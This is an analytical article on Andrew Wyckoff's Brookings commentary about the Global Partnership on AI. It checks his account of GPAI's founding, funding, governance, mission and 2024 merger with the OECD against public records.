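# Andrew Wyckoff on the Global Partnership on AI and its lessons for new institutions

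## Andrew Wyckoff and the founding of the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative that 14 countries and the European Union launched in June 2020 to promote the responsible development and use of artificial intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris housed its staff, and the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024. Two months later, Brookings published *A new institution for governing AI*, a commentary by former OECD director Andrew Wyckoff on what had gone wrong with the partnership. He argued that a working institution takes much more than a good idea and political backing, and that any new body has to add something to existing ones. His advice was mainly for the United Nations, which was then drawing up its own plans for AI.

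### Wyckoff's vantage point

Wyckoff ran the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation from July 2009 to July 2023. According to his CV, Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, the directorate had 200 staff and an annual budget of 20 million euros, and it hosted GPAI among other entities. He also oversaw the creation of the OECD's working party on AI, according to his biography, Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*. In September 2023 he joined the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, where he was still writing on AI governance in August 2026 as a contributor to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

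So he knew GPAI directly for its first three years, and he was already in his post when Canada and France were negotiating over it. Few people outside those two governments can have seen more of how it came about. But his career also makes him an interested party. His directorate housed GPAI's staff while producing its own AI policy work, and he concludes in his commentary that absorbing GPAI into the OECD will fix most of what was wrong with it. He is sometimes the only source for what governments privately wanted. Anyone can check his dates and his accounts of public texts, and some of them are wrong.

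### The OECD, the G7 and a hosted secretariat

The OECD and the G7 are both central to GPAI's history. The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries, with 37 members when GPAI began. It gathers data, compares national policies and negotiates standards that guide governments but are not legally binding. The G7 is an informal group made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU also taking part. It has no permanent staff. Its presidency passes to a different country each year, and that country sets the agenda and hosts the summit. This makes the G7 useful for announcing projects but poorly suited to sustaining them, because a government with its own projects takes over a year later.

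A hosted secretariat avoids this problem. A secretariat is the permanent staff that organises an international body's meetings and work, and a new body can use one housed in an existing organisation instead of building its own. The OECD (2020) described the plan for GPAI on the day it launched. A secretariat inside the OECD would support GPAI's own governing bodies, a Council and a Steering Committee. The OECD would attend those bodies as a permanent observer, and its experts would take part in the working groups. The OECD would therefore supply the staff and administration, while GPAI's members would decide what it did. Countries outside the OECD could also join, and India and Singapore were among the founders.

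### From a study group to a partnership

Wyckoff starts the history in Takamatsu, Japan, where he writes that the G7's information and communications technology ministers proposed the international governance of AI for the first time in 2016. Other documents support this only in part. The G7's *Chair’s Summary* of a digital ministers' meeting in Paris in May 2019 welcomes the AI work of the Japanese, Italian and Canadian presidencies, and Japan held the presidency in 2016. Byrd (2020), in *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, a University of Toronto study of whether G7 members keep their promises, dates the leaders' first discussion of AI to the 2017 summit in Taormina, Italy. The ministers could well have raised the subject a year before their leaders did, but Wyckoff is the only source here for the claim that they proposed anything as definite as "governance".

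In his opening paragraphs, Wyckoff says Canada held the G7 presidency in 2017 and France in 2018, which puts the Canadian proposal a year too early. Italy held the presidency in 2017, Canada in 2018 and France in 2019. The error looks like a slip, because elsewhere in the commentary he dates the original ambition to 2018 and the French summit to 2019.

The proposal dates from 7 June 2018, just before Canada's G7 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec. In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the two countries' ministers called for an "international study group" on AI, which did not yet have a name. It would include government experts, scientists, and people from industry and civil society. The group would work independently, supported by a small permanent structure, and a task force would settle the details by the end of the year.

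Canada and France each had their own reasons for sponsoring the partnership. Canada had a C$125 million national AI strategy, and President Emmanuel Macron had announced in March 2018 that France would spend €1.5 billion on AI by 2022. Wyckoff adds that Montreal was a centre of AI research in a province that mattered politically to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, that Macron wanted French influence in world affairs, and that the two men got on.

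In December 2018, at a G7 conference in Montreal, the study group became the International Panel on AI (IPAI) and received a mandate. Under terms published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request and track AI work elsewhere. It was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has scientists review published climate research and report to governments on what is known, but does no research of its own.

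Chivot writes in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI” Will Only Set Back Global* that France promoted the new panel in Montreal as "an IPCC of AI", and she thought the plan would do harm. The comparison was ambitious because nearly every government in the world belongs to the IPCC, while IPAI at that point had two sponsors.

More governments showed interest the following spring. In May 2019 Canada and France released a draft declaration of shared values for discussion. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the EU as having expressed interest. Every G7 member except the United States was now either a sponsor or interested. Canada and France planned to launch the panel formally in August, at the French summit in Biarritz.

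That same month, the OECD's members, including the United States, adopted the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, known as the OECD AI Principles. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It consists of five principles for trustworthy AI, based on values such as human rights, and five recommendations for national policy and international co-operation. In June the G20, a larger group of major economies, based its own AI principles on the OECD's. By that summer, the United States had endorsed the OECD's finished text but not Canada and France's draft declaration, which probably partly explains why GPAI was eventually based on the OECD principles.

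The planned launch at Biarritz did not happen. In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), dated 26 August, the leaders wrote only that they "acknowledge" the "Global Partnership on AI, an initiative proposed by Canada and France". They also welcomed the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI, in line with its Recommendation. "Acknowledge" is about the weakest support a diplomatic text can give, but the American president was one of the leaders behind this joint strategy.

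Wyckoff writes that every G7 member at Biarritz except the United States supported the proposal. "Support" overstates the position of at least one member, Japan. In a November 2019 interview in Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019), Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice-minister for innovation policy, said his country was "not yet" taking part in the negotiations because the idea was not clear enough. At that stage the talks mainly involved French and Canadian officials.

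### The American refusal and reversal

The Trump administration objected that the partnership put too much weight on regulation and would hold back American innovation. According to TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020), officials also feared for American technology companies, even though GPAI's recommendations would not be binding and it would have no power over private firms. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, made a different argument in January 2020, telling *Wired* that Western countries needed common rules if they did not want a Chinese model of AI.

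Four months later, Washington changed its mind at an online meeting of the G7's science and technology ministers on 28 May 2020, which was mostly about the pandemic. Inside Global Tech's *White House Hosts G7 Science and Technology Ministerial on COVID-19* (2020) lists five aims from the ministers' declaration, with advancing GPAI last, after medical research, open data, supercomputing and broadband.

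Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave reasons for the US joining that were largely about China. He told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations (Manufacturing Business Technology, *US Joins International AI Panel*). He admitted to Bloomberg that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements, but said this one mattered as a check on China's approach (South China Morning Post, *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*). This fits Wyckoff's account that the Americans joined partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China.

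Kratsios's second reason, which got less attention, was that negotiations over the previous year had changed the partnership's scope. He told the Associated Press that the Americans had been careful to establish that GPAI would not be a "standard-setting or policy-making body". This may have mattered as much as the argument about China. The French had been making that argument since at least January without success, whereas negotiators could change the scope to suit Washington. The public statements do not show which reason was decisive, but American membership required a narrower body than the one Canada and France had proposed.

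### The launch

GPAI launched on 15 June 2020, when the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2020) issued a joint statement from its 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Some reports date the launch to 28 May. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), for example, says GPAI was formally launched that day with the G7 countries alone. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's later notice, *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, says more precisely that the G7 countries agreed in May to launch it.

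The members promised to support the development and use of AI in keeping with human rights and "our shared democratic values, as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". They set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and asked the experts to look first at how AI could help with COVID-19. Centres in Montreal and Paris would support the experts. According to two footnotes to the statement, the EU had not yet completed its accession and the arrangements for the secretariat at the OECD were still in their "final stages", a small example of Wyckoff's point about ideas and administration.

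The OECD also stood to gain. Its staff wrote in *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, published on the day of the launch, that every country joining GPAI would commit to the values in the AI Principles, so the partnership would spread them beyond the governments that had already signed up. Forty-four governments had done so by then. Wyckoff gives the same number for 2019, but Global Government Forum counted 42 at the time of adoption.

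### Who changed the name

Wyckoff writes that American membership led to the change of name from IPAI to GPAI, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the name had changed nine months before the United States joined. Canada and France were still using "IPAI" in May 2019, and the Prime Minister of Canada used it again in a note on a meeting with Macron shortly before Biarritz. By 26 August, the G7 leaders were writing "Global Partnership on AI".

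The OECD's role was also public early. Macron announced in October 2019 that the OECD would host the secretariat, and Science|Business described the plan in November, in the same article that quoted Wyckoff on the OECD's AI work. Wyckoff says that the United States supported this arrangement and suggested the AI Principles as a foundation. It may well have done both, but either from outside the partnership or by endorsing a plan that others had already made.

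A weaker version of the claim, that Canada and France dropped the old name to win over the Americans, fits the dates much better. The name changed in the summer of 2019, when they needed American agreement to the Biarritz text, and Kratsios's year of negotiations began at about the same time. The motive is also believable, since the administration had announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. But only Wyckoff connects the name to climate. The sponsors could also have wanted a word that sounded less like a panel of scientists and more like a group of governments, and the Canadian and G7 texts from that summer contain no explanation for the change.

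## How GPAI was run, funded and directed

For its first four years, GPAI was a separate body with a hosted secretariat. In his Brookings commentary, Wyckoff says it struggled during that time with its structure, budget and mission. GPAI's rules and the reports by its experts and its Montreal centre, all public, support much of what he says but also show that he exaggerates in places.

### The path of a project

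Two Expert Support Centres, originally called Centres of Expertise, each supported two of GPAI's four working groups. CEIMIA, a non-profit in Montreal, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance. A centre in Paris at Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation.

One data governance project dealt with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse sensitive data without handing the raw records to one another. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a project like this went through five steps:

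1. The working group proposed it to the Steering Committee, which had six government and six expert members.
2. The Steering Committee combined the year's proposals into a work plan, and the Executive Council, where every member government had a seat, approved the plan.
3. The experts carried out the project, with at least three of them as leaders. The centre planned their meetings, managed outside money and hired contractors.
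4. The group sent drafts to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council for comment, and the Multistakeholder Experts Group, the full body of about 150 experts, reviewed the result.
5. Ministers from the member countries discussed it at their annual meeting.

The privacy experts chose pandemics and urban transport as their test cases and partnered with a Singaporean government agency. By March 2024 they had delivered an introductory demonstration.

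Formally, Canada and France had no special power over any of this. The Council voted only if a member objected, and then needed a two-thirds majority. The experts elected the co-chairs of the working groups. Three of the eight co-chairs came from Canadian or French institutions, according to the membership lists in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, published for the 2022 summit in Tokyo.

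Wyckoff complains that the founders controlled the work anyway, because their two centres oversaw everything of substance, and that other members never felt GPAI was theirs. The rules describe the centres' job as "operational and administrative assistance", but such a role can carry a lot of influence when the experts are volunteers. GPAI asked its unpaid experts for about six to eight hours a month, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), and the rules kept the secretariat in Paris out of the technical side of their work. The centres' employees were therefore the main people working on the projects day to day. People who plan the meetings, hold the budget and find the contractors will have a strong say in what volunteers do.

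CEIMIA also had a national role. Its *Activity Report*, which runs to March 2024, lists five strategic objectives, the second of which is to showcase the AI work of Quebec and Canada. The report also says that 56% of the projects CEIMIA supported, some of them outside GPAI, involved experts or organisations from Quebec or the rest of Canada. This was not improper, since Canada was paying, but a minister from another country could reasonably conclude that the Montreal centre worked for Canada first.

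GPAI (2024), a concept note on the partnership's future, describes the agreement for hosting the secretariat as a memorandum between the OECD and GPAI's founders, Canada and France. The other members relied on the secretariat's staff but had not signed the agreement.

Wyckoff overstates the problem when he says the structure left outsiders, "or even the OECD itself", no clear channel to contribute. The 2022 rules required every working group to invite the OECD, so that the two bodies would not duplicate each other's work. GPAI's experts also produced a report with the OECD on the environmental effects of AI computing.

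Other members gained some influence too. The 2022 rules allowed their national AI institutes to support individual projects, with the Executive Council's approval. In 2021 the Steering Committee had five government and six non-government members, and it assessed countries that applied to join. The 2022 rules gave the two groups equal seats and made the Executive Council responsible for assessing applicants. In December 2023 the members appointed a third centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo, to support work on generative AI. So the members seem to have shared Wyckoff's diagnosis and begun to act on it well before the merger, though they were slow to appoint a third centre, doing so three and a half years after the launch.

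### Who paid for what

Wyckoff also blames the two-centre structure for much of the money trouble. He counts the centres as government bodies, and writes that it is "nearly impossible" for foreign governments to give money to another government. He does not explain why, but the likely reasons are that parliaments vote money for their own country's purposes and auditors want to know what it bought. A grant to a French state institute would pay French salaries under French rules, and the donor would have little say. Finance ministries have a routine way to pay an international organisation, because its members approve its budget together and have all accepted its financial rules.

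CEIMIA's experience shows that "nearly impossible" is too strong. It reports raising more than C$7.7 million from outside sources, and the three largest items came from abroad:

- C$3.3 million from the UK for projects on data justice and data trusts
- C$2.1 million over three years, also from the UK, for a database to support carbon neutrality
- C$1.5 million from Singapore for the privacy project

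CEIMIA's status as a non-profit probably made this easier. Still, both countries were paying for particular projects they wanted. Nobody outside Canada and France seems to have wanted to pay for the general running of the working groups.

According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), Alan Paic, who headed the GPAI secretariat, told a UN internet governance meeting in October 2023 that France and Canada had historically provided the baseline money for projects. He said a common pool open to all members would now add to it. The rules had provided for such a pool since November 2022. A month after Paic spoke, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) still described the base funding as coming from Canada and France.

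The secretariat had its own budget, which depended on what members chose to give. In 2021 GPAI asked them for "voluntary financial contributions" or the loan of staff. Under firmer rules in 2022, members were to pay equal shares and commit the money before the year began, but the payments were still voluntary and the Council could grant exceptions. The rules also made the secretariat's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

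A manager who learns each winter what next year's income will be cannot safely offer long contracts, and people on short contracts leave when they find steadier work. Wyckoff says that staff turned over frequently and that GPAI lost its early momentum as a result. He is the only source here for the turnover, but one would expect it with a budget like this.

Wyckoff concludes that any new international body should plan on at least US$5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. He does not show how he arrived at the figure, so it is best read as the judgement of someone who had managed this kind of budget. Readers can compare it with the pledge that Science|Business reported at GPAI's launch and the secretariat contribution given in the 2024 concept note.

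| | Stated amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's pledge to GPAI | up to C$15 million over five years | up to C$3 million |
| Contributions to the secretariat | EUR 54,000 per member | about EUR 1.6 million if all 29 members paid (an illustration, not a reported total) |
| Wyckoff's minimum for a new body | US$25–35 million over five years | US$5–7 million |

At 2024 exchange rates, the two GPAI figures add up to a little under US$4 million a year, not counting France's spending. If France spent about as much as Canada, which is only a guess, the total would be roughly US$6 million, inside Wyckoff's range. GPAI may therefore have had nearly enough money overall, but it was split between separate offices with separate rules, and the secretariat's share was never certain for long. On this reading, guaranteed funding matters at least as much as the amount.

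### Two ideas of the job

Wyckoff suspects that GPAI's mission did the most damage, because participants understood it differently. The founding texts show how that could happen, since the role they describe changed from advising governments to something closer to practical project work. In 2018 the Prime Minister of Canada's mandate for IPAI, the panel that became GPAI, was to produce analysis that would "guide AI policy development" and the responsible use of AI. Two years later, GPAI promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" through research and "applied activities". The founders had dropped the phrase about guiding policy and now credited the OECD with "international AI policy leadership".

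Experts who expected to advise governments had good reason to. A paper on the planned panel from the French government's Direction générale des Entreprises said participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" the panel's conclusions. At the 2021 summit, Macron asked the experts to be a "beacon" and told them it would then be up to heads of state and government to decide on collective rules.

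According to Wyckoff, the United States and some large European countries were adamant "from the outset" that making policy was a job for officials with formal mandates, at places like the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to provide practical tools for carrying out policy. That may be true of 2020, after the Americans had negotiated a narrower body, but it does not fit 2018, when Canada and France wrote policy guidance into the mandate.

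GPAI put the narrower version in its rules in November 2022. It would concentrate on applying AI and implementing the OECD principles, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". But the same rules said that projects should help inform members' policy-making and that working groups could make practical recommendations, so an expert could read the rules as allowing policy advice.

The experts' report for the same Tokyo summit took a much broader view. In the foreword, their outgoing chair, Joanna Shields, wrote that GPAI's role to "set the standards" for using AI had never been more important. The experts recommended that governments consider a formal framework for regulating AI, or else industry guidelines, and consider adding broader data rights to their data protection laws. The two documents differ so much that the people behind them seem not to have agreed on what GPAI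 was for.

A year later, the experts had moved somewhat closer to the governments' view. Inma Martinez, who succeeded Shields, said at the October 2023 meeting that the Council had asked the experts for "real actionable solutions that go beyond policy", though she added that of course they advised on policy too.

### What the projects produced

In Wyckoff's view, the confusion led to "a dearth of useful outputs", though there was no shortage of outputs overall. The experts say they delivered 18 projects in 2023, and they planned 25 for 2024. CEIMIA alone counts 50 deliverables from 28 projects, GPAI's and its own, and classes 34 of the deliverables as applied. The projects were small. CEIMIA put a little over C$3.5 million of seed money into them, or about C$125,000 each on average. Whether the outputs were useful depends on who used them, and the reports contain much less information about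 that.

One of the more practical products was a web portal for small and medium-sized businesses, built with technical support from AI Singapore. A firm could read about how similar companies used AI, measure how ready it was to do the same, and search for a suitable supplier. France, Germany, Poland and Singapore had field-tested the portal by late 2022, and Martinez named the same four countries as its test sites in October 2023. Neither she nor the experts' reports gave the number of firms that had used it, so there is no evidence that it changed much for small businesses.

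The UK-funded work on data justice produced guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities on how data collection can treat groups unfairly. Twelve partner organisations in low- and middle-income countries tested the guides. When the guides were finished, most of the governments they were meant for had not yet taken them up. The experts then planned a campaign for early 2023 to interest GPAI's own member countries in the recommendations.

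A third project may have had the most influence. GPAI's experts argued that any company releasing a foundation model, the kind of large AI model behind modern chatbots, should have to provide a way to detect text the model had written. Martinez said the idea had gone before the European Parliament and the US Congress and was making its way into amendments to the EU's AI Act. She chaired the experts, so she was describing her own group's success, and other people were pressing for similar rules. If she was right, though, GPAI's most influential product was policy advice, the kind of work its governments had wanted it to leave to others.

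In 2022, the experts' "overarching priority" was a closer connection with member governments. Their first recommendation was that each government consider adopting projects, either by joining a project's steering group or by helping to expand it. They cited the work with the UK and Singapore as the model and asked more governments to do the same.

GPAI made some progress in 2023. After the release of ChatGPT, the experts held an open meeting with governments on generative AI in May, and a two-day workshop in Montreal in September produced 44 proposals. The organisers had also planned a workshop group on climate change, one of GPAI's stated priorities, but cancelled it because too few people were interested. Martinez wrote that the May meeting happened only because American officials had asked for a quick analysis and she happened to have a direct relationship with one member. Experts and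 governments already met in the Steering Committee, normally twice a year, but Martinez wanted an easier way for the experts to bring new developments to members' attention. The experts' 2023 report ended with another request for members to adopt projects, this time because the new ones needed more money than Canada and France were providing.

Wyckoff is wrong if he means that GPAI produced little, but he is mostly right about the usefulness of its work. The best-documented users were the governments that had paid for a project or helped to build it.

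### The OECD's competing work

Wyckoff contrasts this record with the OECD's. He credits the OECD's own network of AI experts with helping to produce a definition of AI, an AI classification scheme that others used in managing risk, work on defining and tracking AI incidents, and a growing catalogue of tools for problems such as biased training data. This is modest, technical work that officials in many countries need. A government drafting a law on AI has to define it, and two countries cannot compare their records of harm from AI until they agree on what counts as an incident.

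The OECD already had a network of AI experts when GPAI launched, so the timing does not quite support Wyckoff's claim that the OECD "filled the vacuum" GPAI had left. The two bodies worked alongside each other from the start, and by 2024 their expert groups overlapped. GPAI had a group on data governance, and the OECD had one on AI data and privacy. The OECD also had a group on computing and climate, which GPAI's responsible AI experts also covered.

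Wyckoff is praising the work of his own former directorate here, so he may be biased. But whatever the quality of its work, the OECD had the advantage that its experts advised committees of government officials, who could turn a good draft into an agreed international text. Under the rules, a GPAI working group's report was the "sole responsibility" of its experts, and the annual reports carried a notice that they did not necessarily reflect the views of GPAI or its members. An expert who wanted to affect policy and had a few spare hours a month had good reason to spend them at the OECD, and Wyckoff says that many were drawn there.

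### Growth in membership

Wyckoff gives GPAI unreserved credit only for its diplomatic success. It grew from 15 founding members to 25 by late 2022 and 29 by October 2023, counting the EU. The new members included Argentina, Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Turkey, which extended the membership beyond the G7 governments that had launched the idea. Wyckoff calls this an impressive achievement at a time when international co-operation was under strain, and credits Canada and France for it.

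According to Wyckoff, GPAI attracted members partly by letting them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, but this expectation also left its secretariat short of reliable funding. GPAI had 46 participating countries and regions as of April 2026, according to NICT's *What is GPAI?*, but most of the increase since 2023 came from the merger, which by Wyckoff's count brought the total to 44.

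## How the merger with the OECD works and what it changed

In his commentary, Wyckoff presents the merger as a "mid-course correction" for a body with the wrong structure, an unreliable budget and a confused mission. He leaves out the immediate cause, which was that GPAI's secretariat was about to lose its home.

### The deadline behind the merger

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members tried to negotiate a new agreement that year but failed, according to the secretariat's June 2024 concept note on the merger. The secretariat did not record why the talks failed. The members extended the old agreement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and a working group that initially had 18 members met five times to discuss what to do next.

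The group put two options to the Executive Council on 7 March. GPAI could keep its governing bodies and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. The Council chose the joint body. If GPAI had left, it would have had to find a new host in under four months, so the deadline probably made the merger more likely whatever members thought of GPAI's structure.

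The last steps of the merger were hurried. The Executive Council approved the final concept note on 26 June and gave ministers two days to comment, with silence counting as approval. A week later in New Delhi, ministers issued a declaration announcing the "integrated partnership", and GPAI (2024) attached the note to it.

Wyckoff expected GPAI's work under the new arrangement to feed directly into OECD soft law, meaning its non-binding standards. He also expected stable funding and a place for experts in the discussions. He thought the membership would be diverse enough to avoid complaints about exclusivity but small enough "to be agile and get things done".

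### Who decides, and who can stop a report

The main decision-making body is the Plenary, where every member has a seat. It meets at least twice a year to adopt the programme of work and the budget, admit new members and approve publications. Ministers meet as the Council, normally once a year, to give general direction and endorse the Plenary's decisions. Between Plenary meetings, a Steering Group of interested governments, experts and outside groups prepares proposals but cannot make decisions. A single secretariat at the OECD supports all three bodies.

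The Plenary decides by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Under GPAI's old rules, a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council could override an objection. Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community attend the Plenary as observers, so they can speak but cannot block decisions.

A report in the common programme goes through these stages:

| Stage | Who does the work | Who can stop it |
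|---|---|---|
| Programme of work | The Steering Group prepares it and the Plenary adopts it | Any member |
| Outline | The secretariat drafts it with experts, then takes comments from the Steering Group and the Plenary | Nobody has a formal veto |
| Full text | The secretariat writes it in consultation with experts | Nobody has a formal veto |
| Approval and declassification | The Plenary agrees to the text and to its public release | Any member |

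The secretariat has no vote at any stage, but it writes the outline and the text. Under the old rules, it had to stay out of the technical side of the experts' work.

A report on agentic AI shows the process in practice. Two officials from the OECD's AI division prepared it, according to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land. The fourth Plenary discussed the report in November 2025, as did a workshop of more than 190 experts, and 16 national delegations contributed. The OECD published it on 13 February 2026, about three months after the Plenary, which is quick for a text that so many governments had to accept.

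The paper distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI. An AI agent is a system that acts with some autonomy and uses tools to reach specific goals. In agentic AI, several co-ordinated agents pursue more complex aims over longer periods. The paper also sets out four levels of autonomy, from systems that only make recommendations to systems that act without human involvement. Wyckoff admired this kind of modest definitional work at the OECD before the merger.

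### What the experts gave up

GPAI's working groups used to be responsible for their own reports. Now the experts advise on a text that OECD staff write and governments approve. In its post about the agentic AI report, *What agentic AI is and does*, the OECD credits an expert group with developing it, and the experts may well have shaped it a great deal. But they could not have published it under the GPAI name without the Plenary's agreement.

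This matters most when experts want to say something a government dislikes. For example, the experts have called for AI-written text to be detectable. They could repeat that call under the GPAI name today only if no member objected, and the members include the United States, which insisted in 2020 that GPAI would not make policy.

In return, the experts got the governments' attention, which they had spent 2022 and 2023 asking for. An approved report now has every member's consent. The co-chairs of the expert working groups sit on the Steering Group and attend the Plenary, so they can argue with officials directly. Wyckoff wrote that busy experts need to know what role and impact they will have. Their role is certainly clearer now, but it is smaller, and their impact is harder to judge from outside. According to GPAI's web page *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the expert community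 has more than 500 members. GPAI's old group had about 150, but the new community began as a merger of that group with the OECD's network, so its size is little evidence of whether experts find the work worthwhile.

Experts can still bypass the Plenary by running projects outside the common programme under an "affiliated" brand, with a logo that links the work to GPAI but marks it as separate. They must notify the members through the secretariat, and the members have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand. The concept note contains no rule for what happens if a government objects, so experts might have less freedom in a real dispute than the written procedure suggests. The common budget does not fund affiliated projects, so experts also need a sponsor.

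The most likely sponsors are the three Expert Support Centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, which Canada, France and Japan still fund directly. This arrangement is the largest surviving piece of the old GPAI. Under the concept note, each centre has a seat on the Steering Group and can propose practical projects and lead initiatives such as a proposed "Lab, Incubator, and Academy". The merger ended the founders' control that Wyckoff had complained about and gave the main programme to the secretariat, but it also gave the centres a more formal say in planning.

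The centres, now called Centres of the GPAI Expert Community, are still active. A GPAI innovation workshop at NICT in Tokyo drew more than 170 people in May 2025, according to the OECD's page *AI Risk & Accountability*. In February 2026 the three centres told ministers about their work on AI pilots, competitions and discussions with young people. The official summary of that meeting has no figures on users or results, so the usefulness of the centres' projects is as hard to measure as before the merger.

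### Money

The secretariat now relies mainly on the OECD's core budget, to which all OECD members contribute. Members outside the OECD pay EUR 20,000 a year, compared with the EUR 54,000 that each member contributed to the old secretariat. Governments can also make voluntary contributions to particular projects.

Wyckoff predicted stable funding, and the merger's design provides it. OECD members owe dues every year, so the secretariat no longer has to wait to see which governments will pay. The OECD's financial rules also cover the partnership, so it needs no separate funding agreement and the members avoided another round of hosting talks.

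Stable funding could still turn out to be too little. The eight members now outside the OECD each pay EUR 20,000 a year, for a total of EUR 160,000, enough for perhaps one or two officials. Nearly all other funding depends on how much of its budget the OECD gives to AI, and neither Wyckoff nor the secretariat gave that figure. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the merged GPAI meets Wyckoff's minimum budget for a new body.

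The core budget also does not cover several things people associate with GPAI. National governments pay for the centres, sponsors pay for affiliated projects, and the country chairing the Council is expected to pay for its meetings.

### Equal footing and new members

The partnership began with 44 countries, the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The EU also takes part. All members are on an "equal footing", which the concept note defines as "no distinctions or disparities between members" in any aspect of the partnership's operation. A country outside the OECD has the same power as the United States to block a report or a new member. The secretariat was also arranging to make citizens of every member country eligible for its jobs.

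The choice of chairs has matched this so far. India and Slovakia co-chaired the Plenary for the rest of 2024, followed by Serbia and Slovakia in 2025 and Singapore and South Korea in 2026. Each pair has had one OECD member and one non-member.

But countries outside the OECD have equal footing only within GPAI. The partnership approves its own budget, which then becomes part of the overall OECD budget, and only OECD members vote on that. They also have the final vote on OECD recommendations, the main form of soft law that Wyckoff had in mind. Brazil or India can therefore help shape a GPAI report but can't vote on the standard that results from it.

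A country that wants to join must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI. It must also show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights" and can nominate knowledgeable experts. Existing members then decide by consensus whether to admit it.

When the OECD (2024) announced the merger, it said the partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies. In February 2026, ministers welcomed the first two new members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, bringing the total to 46 countries plus the EU. The World Bank classifies both as high-income countries. Saudi Arabia's admission also raises doubts about how strictly the members apply the human rights condition, given the country's record. The ministers gave no reasons in their summary.

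Wyckoff's claim that the merger increased diversity is true of the OECD's AI work, which gained six countries, but not of GPAI. Before the merger, six of GPAI's 28 member countries (21%) were outside the OECD. The merger added 16 countries, all OECD members, which lowered the share to 14%. Malta and Saudi Arabia have since joined, raising it to 17%. GPAI has also grown more slowly since the merger, with two new members in 19 months, compared with 14 in the 40 months after its launch.

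### Meetings and output since 2024

The first Council meeting after the merger took place in Belgrade on 4 December 2024. Ministers discussed a declaration that, among other things, confirmed GPAI's name "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" (GPAI, 2024). Somebody suggested adding a reference to the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency. The chair left it out because the members did not all agree, according to the published meeting record (GPAI, 2025). The omission was minor but typical of decisions made by consensus, which tends to exclude what some members dislike.

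The EU also needed more time for its internal approvals, as Serbia's science minister told the news agency Tanjug in *Begovic* (2024). Its member states finished voting on 19 December, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024), so the declaration was delayed by about two weeks. Neither episode did much harm, since the text was not binding. A dispute over something with real consequences would better test Wyckoff's prediction about agility.

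The following year was less orderly. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* reported that France hosted a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris with Serbia and Slovakia. The meeting was probably held around the AI summit there in February 2025. Slovakia then planned a GPAI summit in Bratislava for 25–26 November, with a Council meeting and a "Bratislava Declaration" to guide work in 2026. It described these plans to other EU governments in the Council of the EU's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025).

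Bratislava did host an AI forum that week. Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, describes it as a high-level AI summit, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on skills, but does not mention a GPAI Council. The ministers who met the following February still cited the Belgrade Declaration as their guide, which suggests that the Bratislava declaration never appeared. The Plenary, by contrast, met more often than the rules require, first in November 2024 and for the fourth time a year later.

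The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. In the official summary, GPAI (2026) reported that ministers had "underlined the success of the integrated partnership", but these were the partnership's own members assessing their own decision. Their list of key projects is more informative:

- wider tracking of national AI policies, with new live data on computing capacity and investment
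- improvements to the reporting framework for the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers
- further analysis of agentic AI and other new developments
- more open-source tools for the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
- a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI
- a study of AI in agriculture and other priority sectors

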